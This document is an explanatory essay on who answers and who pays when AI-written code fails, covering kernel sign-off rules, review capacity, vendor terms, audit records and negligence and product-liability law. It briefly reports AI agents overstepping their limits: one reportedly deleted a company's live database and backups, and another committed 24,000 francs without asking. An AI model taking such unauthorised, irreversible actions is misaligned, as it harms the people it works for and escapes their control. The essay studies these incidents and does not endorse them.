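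A person can be accountable without having written the code, caused the failure or been at fault. Omar may have to explain his two-second timeout because it triggered the double charges. If he can show that he checked everything he should have, he has been accountable but was not at fault.

### The submitter answers

One common rule is that whoever submits or merges code answers for it, regardless of the tool used to write it. The Linux kernel project applies this rule to patches (proposed changes) written with AI. Its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line to a patch. Contributors use that line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, and only a human can legally certify this. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check the licensing, add the line and take "full responsibility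 for the contribution". Maintainers who pass the patch on add their own sign-offs, so a merged patch usually has several names on it.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds that submitters must understand the whole patch and be able to defend it. If they can't, maintainers may reject it without a detailed review. Maintainers can also ask for more tests or a fuller explanation, which makes them a forum in Bovens's sense. Hansen wrote in *Documentation*, the commit message that introduced these guidelines, that they contain no fundamentally new rules and restate what the project had expected for years.

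Dana submitted and merged the retry loop, so by this standard she answers for it. If she couldn't have told a reviewer what happens when a payment is slow, she would also have broken the rule when she opened the pull request, even though nobody had lost any money yet.

The kernel project has kept this rule but given up on labelling AI-assisted patches. Its policy originally asked for an "Assisted-by" tag that named the model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names were free advertising for software companies. By October, developers were proposing to drop the tag. Only about 10% of 18,533 recent commits had one, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know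 about the tag, and others left it out on purpose. The policy no longer asks for the tag.

A critic in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when serious defects appear, it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code introduced them. That makes it harder to compare the defect rates of AI and human code, but it matters much less for accountability, because the sign-off names a person either way. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor produced a patch, since that affects how they review it. Contributors can tell them in the cover letter, which introduces a set of patches but doesn't become part of the code's history.

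AI now also reviews Linux kernel patches, but a human still has to sign off on them. In *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, Posch (2026) reports that developers run several models on each patch to weed out false findings.

### Why make a person answer?

People who support this rule usually argue that a person can explain and repair the code, whereas a tool can't, and that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result.

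The claim about repair is out of date, and the kernel's instructions contradict it. They tell AI assistants that write up a bug to fix it as well, because an assistant that can find a bug can nearly always fix it. They also recommend doing both in the same session, while the model still has its earlier reasoning available.

An agent can also explain what Dana's loop does, perhaps better than she can. It is less reliable at explaining why the key is missing, because a new session has no memory of writing the loop and can only interpret the code and any surviving transcript. Dana may not be able to explain the omission either, if she never thought about duplicate payments.

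The agent has no way to accept consequences. It can't refund a customer, lose the right to merge code or decide that the shop should stop using agents for payments. A person or an organisation must answer for the code, even where an agent is better at debugging, because they can make commitments and change how the work is done.

It is plausible that a named owner takes more care, but there is little direct evidence of this in work with coding agents. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) lists as an open question whether making users responsible would lead them to use the tools more cautiously, or whether telling them they own the output would give them a false sense of security. The reviewers Yu and colleagues studied worked under their own accounts but still commented less as they gained experience, though this may have been because their trust was justified.

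Putting someone's name on an approval can encourage care only if that person has the time to check the change and the power to refuse it. Kernel maintainers, for example, can reject a patch outright. If Ravi can neither check his queue properly nor hold it up, making him accountable will mostly just worry him.

### Gaps, crumple zones and vacuums

Three well-known criticisms explain how the rule can fail.

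The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. Operators who can't fully predict what a machine will do don't meet the usual conditions for being held responsible, and the machine can't bear responsibility either. Dana could not have predicted that the agent would leave out the request key.

But she didn't need to predict it, because the loop couldn't affect customers until she merged it, and before then she could read it, test it or ask somebody who knew the payment service. Matthias's argument applies better to an agent that runs commands on a live system, where nobody can check them first.

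Even then, a person can accept responsibility in advance by choosing the workflow, without knowing what the AI will do. Under Cursor's terms, which Farrag and Saber quote, customers who turn on automatic execution of generated code agree to bear all the risks, including outages and lost data.

This reply is good when the person roughly understood the risks and had a real choice. Dana chose to give the task to an agent, so it is fair to expect her to explain the result and help repair it, even if she wasn't careless. By the same reasoning, Ravi accepted less responsibility than the manager who chose how many agent-written changes went into his queue.

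In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, which she called a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system's failure can take the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the rest of the system. The overloaded Ravi is an obvious candidate, because the approval shows his name but not the size of his queue.

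The person closest to a failure isn't always a scapegoat, though. If Ravi had had a specialist's knowledge and a quiet morning, he would have had plenty of control. The rule that the submitter answers for a change creates a crumple zone when investigators stop at the first person they identify.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that sometimes there is no suitable person to answer for a change. They distinguish authority, the formal right to make a decision, from capacity, the ability to understand it well enough in the time available to be responsible for it. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when somebody merges or deploys a change but nobody has both authority and capacity.

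Romanchuk and Bondar compare G, the number of decisions that need approval in a given period, with H, the number a person can properly check in that period. Suppose a proper check takes 15 minutes and Ravi has three hours a week for reviews. H is then 12 a week, and if 40 changes arrive each week, G is more than three times H. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that beyond some threshold, reviewers stop checking and approve changes based on substitutes such as passing tests, a practice they call ritual review. More automated tests can make this worse by giving a busy reviewer more passing results to rely on. Better tools may raise the threshold, but agents can always produce enough changes to exceed it.

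The argument is conceptual and has no supporting data. Its claim about a threshold looks doubtful, because the rate of reverted changes stayed flat when the review load doubled at the company He and colleagues studied, and the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study changed gradually. The vacuum also follows partly from the definition of "capacity", which already means understanding enough to deserve responsibility.

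Romanchuk and Bondar look for an owner of each merge. But the manager who set Ravi's queue had authority over it and could easily have worked out that it left too little time for proper checks. The manager was therefore in a position to take responsibility for how the shop reviewed loops, even though nobody may have been able to do so for this particular loop.

Two of their three remedies move responsibility to that level. An organisation can appoint someone to answer for a whole batch or system, or it can let software deploy changes by itself and accept the results as the organisation's own. The third is to slow the agents down until people can keep up. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that reviewers supervise agents, with humans controlling the important gates. Reviewers would keep their authority, but it would mean little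 unless they had enough time and information at those gates.

### What the vendors' terms require

The companies that sell coding agents also place responsibility on the user. Treude compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. These policies usually give users the rights to the output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and legal. OpenAI's users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". GitHub makes Copilot's users fully responsible for its suggestions. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or what the customer paid, whichever is more.

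Replit, Cursor and JetBrains go further and require users to cover certain losses or legal claims that the company faces because of the users' actions. OpenAI does protect business customers against some claims about output, but not if those customers switched off or ignored the relevant safety features.

A developer's responsibility doesn't depend on how much the agent did by itself. A developer who accepts a single suggested line has the same responsibility as Dana, who let the agent write, test and commit a whole change. Treude thinks this approach made sense when a person closely supervised an assistant but is less suitable for agents that plan and carry out long tasks. He suggests that projects separately record who started a task, who approved the plan, who carried out the change, and who merged or deployed it.

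These terms divide responsibility between the vendor and its customer. They don't settle whether Dana or Ravi answers for the loop inside the shop, and the shoppers never agreed to them. Whether a court would enforce them is a separate question. Treude adds that the products rarely show developers these obligations, so a document Dana last saw when she created her account may have required her to check the agent's output.

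### A duty that leaves no record

Farrag and Saber looked for evidence that users do the checking these terms require. In August 2026 they archived 121 items (107 after removing duplicates), including documentation for Copilot's cloud agent, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code and GitHub's pull request controls, as well as 18 policy documents from seven providers. They divided the work into nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running the checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying.

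For each event, they looked for answers to questions about five dimensions of accountability. The last column shows what they found for the approval of a pull request by Copilot's cloud agent.

| Dimension | Question | Approval of Copilot's pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may do this? | Someone other than the agent and the person who assigned the task |
| Execution | Who did it, and under what identity? | That other person |
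| Verification | Who must check, and does the software insist on it? | The agent can't approve its own work; projects can add further requirements |
| Consequence | Who is responsible for the output, the provider or the user? | The user |
| Record | What shows that it happened? | An entry saying that somebody submitted a review |

The answer about consequences comes from the providers' terms and the rest from product documentation, and the two sources have little connection. Farrag and Saber searched all 18 policy documents for words naming the nine events. They found no words for five of the events, and found words for the other four only in unrelated senses, such as the "assignment" of a contract to another company. The terms make users responsible for output in general but don't specify when anyone should check it.

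Farrag and Saber examined all 36 combinations of tool and event and found no record showing that a user had carried out this duty. The available records show that somebody clicked, committed or merged. The audit log fields that GitHub lists for a submitted review don't include what the reviewer assessed, or whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented.

The pull request normally still shows who approved a change after GitHub's audit log expires at 180 days, so Farrag and Saber go too far when they conclude that the record of approval disappears then. Their main point still holds, because the pull request, like the audit log, doesn't show what Ravi checked.

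Even the requirement to have a check is often optional. The study identified 15 mechanisms that can hold up work until a check takes place, and users can turn 13 of them on or off or may be able to bypass them. For nine of the 15, no vendor clearly states the default. One mechanism that is on by default requires someone to click before automated checks run on Copilot's pull requests, but that person doesn't have to read the code first.

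### When the approver is an agent

One of Cursor's products can classify a pull request by risk and approve it without a human approver if the risk is below a limit the customer has set. It doesn't approve the request if an AI reviewer has reported something that needs human attention, and Cursor warns that the product doesn't replace a full code review. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion the product offers.

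Farrag and Saber don't consider this a contradiction, because people often remain responsible for work they delegate. But a later investigator may be unable to tell who made the judgement, because the automation can run under the account of the person who set it up or under a shared team account. GitHub's log has a field that marks agents, but the documentation doesn't establish that this field would mark these approvals.

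On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that its own AI reviewer could approve pull requests too, if an administrator turns on the feature, which is off by default. Simple bots have approved routine updates for years by following fixed rules, such as accepting any minor update that passes its tests. These newer products instead assess the change itself.

If the shop had used such a product, Dana's short, tidy, tested loop might have been approved and gone live without any reviewer reading it. Whoever set the risk limit would then be the natural person to question, and would have to explain why the shop let software approve changes to payment code. That is a more useful question than why Ravi missed a line.

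The study's negative findings may not all be reliable. A second person independently gave the same classification in 23 of 25 decisions about the checking mechanisms. But when other readers examined eight claims that something was missing from the documentation, they refuted five. The claim that no record shows the user's check was not among them. Other readings of the pages supported that claim, but somebody may still find a counterexample. The study also covers only what vendors document, so it can't show how often teams keep better records of their own or whether the missing records have harmed anyone.

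### Records that would help

Farrag and Saber want platforms to distinguish approvals from comments in their logs, explain the fields that mark agents, and record that the responsible party formed a judgement before the merge. They also suggest that terms identify each mode in which an agent approves or executes changes on its own, and state what the user must do in that mode. Treude would also record the prompts, tool calls and model version, and link them to the resulting code.

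The most useful addition in the double-charge case would have been two sentences from Ravi: "Checked that the order goes through if the first request is lost. Did not check slow payments." The second sentence would have alerted Dana to the gap before she merged the change. After the double charge, the note would have shown what the shop had and hadn't relied on Ravi to check. The kernel's rules already require AI assistants to say when they couldn't test a fix or reproduce a bug.

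When an agent approves a change, the record should also include the version of the code it assessed, the risk score, the limit, and the name of the person who set that limit. The shop should keep the record for as long as customers can reasonably complain, which for a card payment is longer than Claude Code's default retention period of 30 days.

A required note can become another formality. Farrag and Saber acknowledge the objection that reading code leaves no trace, so a compulsory record may show only that someone complied with the rule. If the shop required a note for every change, Ravi would soon be pasting in the same one repeatedly. It makes more sense to require notes on changes that can cost customers money, and to ask what the reviewer tested rather than whether they understood the code, because another developer can repeat a test.

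### Others who could answer

Under Bovens's definition, several people can answer for the same failure, each to a different forum and for a different decision. The shop can therefore hold both Dana and others accountable.

Dana is the best person to explain why the change was made and what she asked the agent to do. But making her the only one to answer for it would be a mistake if she asked for a reviewer because she didn't know the payment service.

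A payments team could answer for all the shop's payment code, no matter who or what wrote it. It would then be responsible for the combination of Dana's loop and Omar's timeout, which neither of them saw as a whole. This resembles the system-level ownership that Romanchuk and Bondar suggest. The weakness is that each of the team's six members can assume someone else is looking after retries, so the team needs a named lead with the power to stop a release.

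The shop has to answer to its customers, because it took their money. It also decides how many changes each reviewer gets and whether anyone has time to read a manual. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Farrag and Saber point out that nothing in the Act classes coding agents as high-risk, so the shop has no such duty under those provisions. It would still be sensible for the shop to meet that standard before holding Ravi to account for an approval.

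The vendor is the only party that can change the agent for every customer at once. If the agent regularly writes payment retries without a request key, the vendor should have to explain why, rather than leave thousands of reviewers to discover the problem separately. The vendor is poorly placed to answer for one shop's decision to merge a particular retry loop, especially if it never saw the payment service's manual. Current terms thoroughly cover individual merge decisions but give customers little help with faults the agent repeats.

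## How the law divides loss between parties at fault

The duty to explain a failure is separate from the duty to pay for it. Someone who loses money through another party's mistake can sometimes recover it by proving negligence under tort law, which lets one private party sue another for a wrong even if they have no contract. If several parties were careless, the court also has to divide the loss, and its method depends largely on whether the person suing was one of them. The rules below are mostly American and vary by state.

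### What negligence requires

The person suing, the claimant, generally has to prove four things, which Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, list with foreseeability as a separate item:

1. Duty: the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care.
2. Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position.
3. Causation: the breach caused the harm, and the harm was a foreseeable result of it.
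4. Damage: the claimant suffered a loss of a kind that courts compensate.

The duty can be very broad. California's general rule makes people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", as quoted in a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of an AI bill.

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts often follow. *Tentative Draft No. 2*, a draft chapter of one Restatement, uses the but-for test for causation and adds a separate rule for cases like the two fires.

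A civil court has to find each element more likely than not. Suppose again that careful reading catches a missing request key 40% of the time. The causal model gave Ravi's approval a modest share of the harm on that basis, but in court the shoppers would have to show that careful reading would probably have caught the flaw. They couldn't show this at 40%, so even a careless review would not count as a cause. If the rate were 60%, they could, and the court would ignore the remaining chance that Ravi would have missed the flaw anyway. Giving the pull request to ten similar developers would therefore produce useful evidence on causation as well as on carelessness.

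### When the claimant was careless too

Contributory fault is a claimant's failure to take reasonable care that helped to cause the claimant's own loss. It is a defence that reduces or defeats the claim. It does not concern how two defendants divide liability between themselves, although people sometimes use the term for any failure with several careless contributors.

It applies if the shop sues the company that sold it the coding agent. The shop would argue that a carefully built agent doesn't retry payments without a key. The vendor would reply that the shop's own people could have read the payment service's manual or tested a slow payment. Courts normally treat employees' carelessness as the employer's own when the employer sues, so any fault of Dana, Ravi or Omar would increase the shop's share.

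It doesn't fit the double-charged shoppers, who only placed an order and waited. They might have been partly at fault if they had pressed "pay" again despite a warning.

The defendant has to prove that the claimant was careless, according to *Premises Liability* (2024), a set of Massachusetts jury instructions. Claimants are expected to use the care that a reasonably careful person would use in similar circumstances. A decision to go without a safeguard can be relevant evidence. In a Massachusetts case about a barn fire, published by Justia, the trial judge properly let the jury hear that the owner had decided not to install sprinklers. A decision by the shop not to test slow payments would be similar.

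An April 2026 incident suggests how the argument might apply to a coding agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, a Cursor agent working on a task in a test environment reportedly used an access token with broad permissions to delete the live database and backups of the company PocketOS. If PocketOS sued, the defendant would ask why the agent could reach a token that allowed it to delete live data.

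### A $1 million loss under three rules

The oldest rule, contributory negligence, defeats the whole claim if the claimant was careless at all. It goes back to the English case of *Butterfield v Forrester* (1809), in which a man recovered nothing after riding his horse fast into a pole that another man had left across the road. A few American states, including Maryland and Virginia, still apply it.

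Pure comparative fault reduces the award by the claimant's percentage of the fault. California's highest court adopted it in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975). Modified comparative fault makes the same reduction but awards nothing if the claimant's share of the fault is too high. Under a 50% bar, a claimant who is half at fault gets nothing. Under a 51% bar, that claimant gets half, and only a claimant more than half at fault gets nothing. Massachusetts (*MA Gen L ch 231 § 85*, 2019) and New Hampshire (*507:7-d Comparative Fault*) use the 51% bar, and both compare the claimant's fault with the combined fault of all the defendants.

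Suppose the double charges cost the shop $1 million in bank fees, extra support staff and lost customers. Refunds don't count toward this loss, since the shop is only returning money it should not have taken. Suppose too that a court accepts the shop's negligence claim against the vendor and finds nobody else at fault.

| Shop's share of the fault | Contributory negligence | Pure comparative fault | 50% bar | 51% bar |
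|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 50% | $0 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| 60% | $0 | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |

Near a cutoff, a tiny disagreement about fault changes the outcome by a lot of money. Under the 51% bar, raising the shop's share of fault from 50% to 51% costs it $500,000. Under pure comparative fault, the same change costs it $10,000.

The outcome can also depend on whether one of the parties has settled. In the barn case, the Massachusetts court decided that the jury did not have to assign a share of fault to a party that had already settled. Suppose the shop is 40% at fault, the vendor 30% and the payment service 30%. If neither defendant settles, the shop can recover because its 40% is less than their combined 60%. If the payment service settles first, the jury compares the shop's 40% with only the vendor's 30%. The shop's share of the fault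 then becomes 57%, so it recovers nothing from the vendor.

Under the Restatement on apportionment, each party's percentage depends on how risky its conduct was, including what it knew, and on how strong the causal connection was between that conduct and the harm. This resembles the weighted Shapley value, except that jurors use no formula, weigh everything at once and don't have to explain how they reached the percentages. English courts also apportion loss routinely, and *The Causal Potency Criterion*, a law review article, cites a study of settlements in which the parties took the claimant's own fault into account in 45% of claims. Goudkamp, who writes about the English rules, argues for more fixed apportionment rules. These would make results easier to predict, but a standard deduction seems hard to set for conduct such as approving a pull request without reading the manual.

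Jurors who dislike the result of a cutoff could adjust their percentages to avoid it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 online participants, who divided the fault in invented accidents involving AI. Participants then learned a legal rule and divided the fault again while a calculator showed how much each party would pay. Where the rule had a cutoff, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in a group whose rules had none. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same reasons as before. So a few people may adjust their percentages to avoid a cutoff, but most participants didn't. Real juries deliberate together, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

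### Who pays for Ravi

The shop was entitled to one payment per order, so it owes the shoppers a refund of the extra charge even if nobody was negligent. Negligence matters for further losses, such as an overdraft fee caused by the extra charge.

If a shopper proves that Ravi was careless, the shop normally pays, because an employer is liable for employees' wrongdoing at work, and reviewing code was Ravi's work. Nguyen and colleagues, citing the Restatement, explain that the employer takes on the employee's entire share of the fault, even in states where each defendant otherwise pays only its own part. They cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and because the total of 64% was above the state's 60% threshold, the employer became liable for the whole loss.

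So whether Ravi or his manager was more at fault usually makes no difference to the shoppers, but it may matter a lot to Ravi, who could lose his job over it.

*Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) describes an imagined judge who tells a developer, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you", because the developer signed off on the release. Criminal courts do sometimes punish individual engineers, as Seemann points out with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. But someone suing over a careless approval has good reason to pursue the company, which has more money than the reviewer.

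An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't be a defendant and a jury can't assign it a share of the fault. Some scholars would still make a company answer for an AI system it deploys as an employer does for an employee, so the shop would answer for its agent as it does for Ravi. Nguyen and colleagues note that this would stop companies from escaping liability by replacing staff with software. It would add little in the case of Dana's loop, because the shop already answers for her decision to merge it.

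### When several defendants are at fault

Suppose the shoppers' overdraft fees come to $100,000, and a court finds the shop 60% at fault, the agent's vendor 30% and the payment service 10%. If all three can pay, each should end up bearing its own share. The choice of rule matters when one of them can't pay. The American Law Institute's Restatement sets out five alternatives, because the states disagree. If the shop goes bankrupt and pays nothing, the five rules divide the loss as follows.

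| Rule | Most the vendor may have to pay | Most the payment service may have to pay | What the shoppers can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Several liability | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with the missing share reallocated | $75,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint liability only for defendants at or above a threshold (here 50%) | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
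| Joint liability for financial losses, several for the rest | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the whole award from any one defendant, but can't collect it twice. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The third rule divides the bankrupt shop's share among the others in proportion to their fault, so the vendor, which was three times as much at fault as the payment service, pays three quarters of the total award. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which a court used the same method to raise two defendants' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%.

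A defendant with a very small share of the fault can be liable for most of the loss. In another Massachusetts case on Justia, a jury put the loss of the claimant, Graci, at $16,300. It found Graci 15% at fault, two defendants 40% each, and a third defendant, Damon, 5%. The judge deducted Graci's 15% and entered judgment for $13,855 against each defendant, so Graci could have collected the full amount from Damon.

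A defendant who pays more than its share can usually claim contribution from the others. The New Jersey Courts, in their guidance on jury instructions, describe the state's contribution law as a way "to prevent a plaintiff from arbitrarily selecting his or her victim". But the shares defendants owe each other don't always depend on fault. In a case on Justia, a defendant named Cantu appealed against an order to contribute $548,516, and Massachusetts's highest court rejected his argument that the judge should have worked out how responsible he was.

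The argument for joint liability is that if one defendant can't pay, a careless company should bear the loss rather than an innocent customer. The argument against it is that a party with a small share of the fault, such as Damon's 5%, can have to pay for the whole loss. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, partly because users often have less money than the companies behind the systems. They admit that it could burden small developers and slow them down. But under their proposal, a small shop with good insurance might also have to pay for a much larger vendor's carelessness if the vendor were beyond the court's reach.

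### What could defeat the claim

The tables assume that the claimant gets as far as a division of fault, which the shop may not manage against its vendor.

The vendor could argue that Dana's merge, Ravi's approval or Omar's new timeout broke the chain of causation between the agent's work and the loss. A later act normally does this only if it was so unusual that the earlier party could not reasonably have foreseen it. Developers often shorten timeouts, and reviewers miss things, so this defence looks weak. It would be much stronger if Dana had known that the key was missing and merged the loop anyway.

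Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, sees a deeper difficulty with foreseeability. A developer can't predict which mistake a model will make, and a user can't predict every step an agent will take. Some scholars answer that it is enough for the general kind of mistake to be foreseeable. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care but thinks it doesn't settle how to divide the fault. A payment retry without a key is an easier case than most, because programmers made that mistake long before coding agents existed and a vendor can easily test for it.

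The contract is a second obstacle, because vendors' terms usually disclaim responsibility for output and may cap what a customer can recover. A cap could reduce the $600,000 in the first table to the price of a subscription. Courts enforce many, but not all, such clauses between businesses. *Defenses*, a textbook chapter from Open Casebook, reproduces a case about a lease that freed a landlord from liability for his own negligence. The court described freedom of contract as basic to the law but also saw a danger in letting people use contracts to avoid liability for their own carelessness.

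The third obstacle, which may be the most serious, is that American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, especially where the parties could have dealt with the risk in a contract. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that, in maritime law, the maker of a commercial product isn't liable in tort when the product damages only itself. The shop's $1 million consists entirely of fees, wages and lost sales, so a court might limit it to a claim under its contract with the vendor, which caps damages. The comparative-fault statutes in Massachusetts and New Hampshire also cover only death, injury and damage to property. The shoppers would face the same problem in recovering their overdraft fees. PocketOS would have a somewhat better argument because it lost data, although not all courts treat data as property.

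Finally, nobody has settled how careful a programmer has to be, whereas lawyers have a clear professional duty. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Yao discusses, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, then kept defending them after the court asked questions. The judge could measure the lawyers' conduct against that duty. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) states the general rule that the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its content, whichever tool drafted it.

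Programmers need no licence, and no comparable rule defines what an approval must involve. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court declined to recognise a separate tort of "computer malpractice". A jury would therefore have to apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care, with help from expert witnesses, the shop's own policies and the payment service's manual.

Common practice is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't settle the matter, because a whole industry can be careless. Ravi's lawyer might point out that most agent pull requests on GitHub have no recorded human review. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), however, a court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tugs didn't carry them. A court could more easily find carelessness in the missing key than in a quick review, since sending a key is established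 practice and the manual calls for it.

Yao also suggests a "Reasonable Agent" standard for the vendor's side. The agent would have to check the limits of its task, say what it doesn't know, confirm important steps with the user and keep a log. Dana's agent might then have told her that it didn't know whether the payment service recognised repeated requests. No court has adopted this standard, and users would soon get into the habit of clicking "yes" if an agent asked them about everything.

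### California's ban on one defence

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Assembly Bill 316, which added the section, became law in October 2025 after a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The vendor developed the agent and the shop used it, so the ban covers both, but it doesn't make either of them liable. The shoppers would still have to prove every element of negligence, and defendants may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The shop and the vendor can therefore each argue that the other was at fault, but neither can assign part of the fault to the agent. *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, a law firm's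 commentary on Mondaq, calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

The ban changes very little for Dana's loop. She asked for retries, the agent wrote them, and people merged and deployed them, so nobody could plausibly say that the agent had acted alone. The ban matters more when an agent acts directly on the world. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to find him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. In California, a defendant in such a case could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent had acted on its own, but could still argue about what was foreseeable.

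Yao would have courts read the interaction log to find where the agent left its authorised task, and choose the legal rule based on how the person and the agent had worked together. If an agent drifts into work nobody asked for, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic" unrelated to the job, for which an employer generally isn't liable. The Davos agent was instead choosing how to reach a goal that its user had set. For that kind of collaboration, Yao looks to rules such as the test for independent contractors, which is based on who controlled how the work was done. A court would mainly need to determine whether the user had accepted a large payment as part of the plan or the agent had chosen it without asking him. Dana's agent also chose how to reach her goal, but she could read its code before merging it. Yao's method requires the log, which vendors or users may have deleted by the time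 anybody sues.

### The European Union's product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, whether or not they were careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Member states must put the rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules apply to products that reach the market from that day.

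The directive's original text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive continued to cover those from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

The directive would help neither the shoppers nor the shop with the double charge. Only natural persons can claim compensation under it, which excludes the shop. It also covers only death and injury, damage to property, and loss of data not used professionally. According to the explanatory recitals that open the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), purely economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. The shoppers would have to rely on contract or another part of national law.

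Suppose instead that the shop also sells a photo app, and that an update written by an agent deletes customers' family pictures. A customer would have to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that Dana or Ravi was careless. The shop could not defend itself by showing that the app had no defect when it first went on sale, because manufacturers remain responsible for updates within their control. It also could not use its terms of service to exclude liability to her. Under the recitals, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

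Under the directive, the shop's liability to the customer would stay the same even if a storage company had also lost the backups it promised to keep. The shop could pay her and then pursue the storage company under national law. If the customer was herself at fault, perhaps because she ignored repeated warnings that the app was about to erase her files, a court could reduce or even refuse her compensation. Where several manufacturers or suppliers are liable for the same damage, they are liable jointly and severally.

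It is less clear whether the customer could also sue the coding agent's vendor. The agent is software and therefore a product, but it isn't a component of the photo app, and the recitals exclude "the mere source code of software" from the products the directive covers. She could argue that the agent itself was unsafe because it wrote code that destroys files. The vendor would answer that the shop decided what to release. Courts will have to decide how far the rules make a coding tool's vendor liable for defective programs the tool wrote.

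The directive also lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has, once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible and within limits that protect trade secrets. For the photo app, that might include the prompt, the agent's log and the review comments. If the shop refused, the court would presume that the app was defective unless the shop proved otherwise. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and proving it would be excessively difficult for technical reasons, so she wouldn't have to explain how an AI system works.

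A claimant has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A local agent transcript that is deleted after 30 days will usually be gone before she sues. The disclosure duty covers evidence at the company's disposal, so it doesn't obviously penalise one whose transcripts expired before anyone complained. That would give companies some incentive to delete transcripts early. But a company that deletes everything loses its best evidence that somebody thought about the risk.

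### Court cases so far

No court decision published up to early December 2026 appears to settle who pays when a person approves AI-written code that later fails. In May, Bloomberg Law's *‘Vibecoding’ Privacy Risks Require Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2026) reported that no federal court had yet addressed a data breach through "vibecoded" software, which people build by describing what they want to an AI. A claimants' lawyer told the publication that such a case was certainly coming, and that whether a person or an AI agent had made the error wouldn't matter much to the law. Lawyers who advise companies recommended keeping prompts and outputs to show that the company took reasonable precautions.

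The best-known candidate is the litigation over Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they might date. Hackers obtained users' photos and identity documents in July 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Trouble Brews for Tea App Amid Vibe Coding Allegations* (2025) describes claims that AI-written code was to blame. That is doubtful for the first leak because, as Willison points out in *Official statement from Tea on their data leak*, the stolen files came from a storage system dating from before February 2024, and AI could hardly have built such an app then. A second breach exposed recent messages, so his argument doesn't rule out AI-written code there.

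The users' claims against Tea include negligence, according to MLex's *Data Privacy*. Mealey's *Women's Dating Advice App Seeks To Dismiss 'Hyperbolic' Data Hack Complaint* (2026) reports that Tea asked the court to dismiss the case in February 2026, arguing in part that the users had suffered no injury. Truth in Advertising's *Tea Dating Advice* lists the consolidated case as pending. A court could decide it on injury alone, without considering who or what wrote the code.

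*Craddock v. OpenAI*, filed in July 2026, is closer to a shop suing its vendor, though it doesn't involve code. The Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* reports that a business owner used ChatGPT to write confidentiality agreements and sent them to manufacturers. She alleges that the agreements were incomplete and inconsistent, and that she reasonably expected accurate output from a product that OpenAI sold as an assistant. If negligence is at issue, OpenAI will presumably argue that she should have had a lawyer check them. The court's ruling on that contributory-fault defence would interest anyone who has merged an agent's code without a specialist's review.

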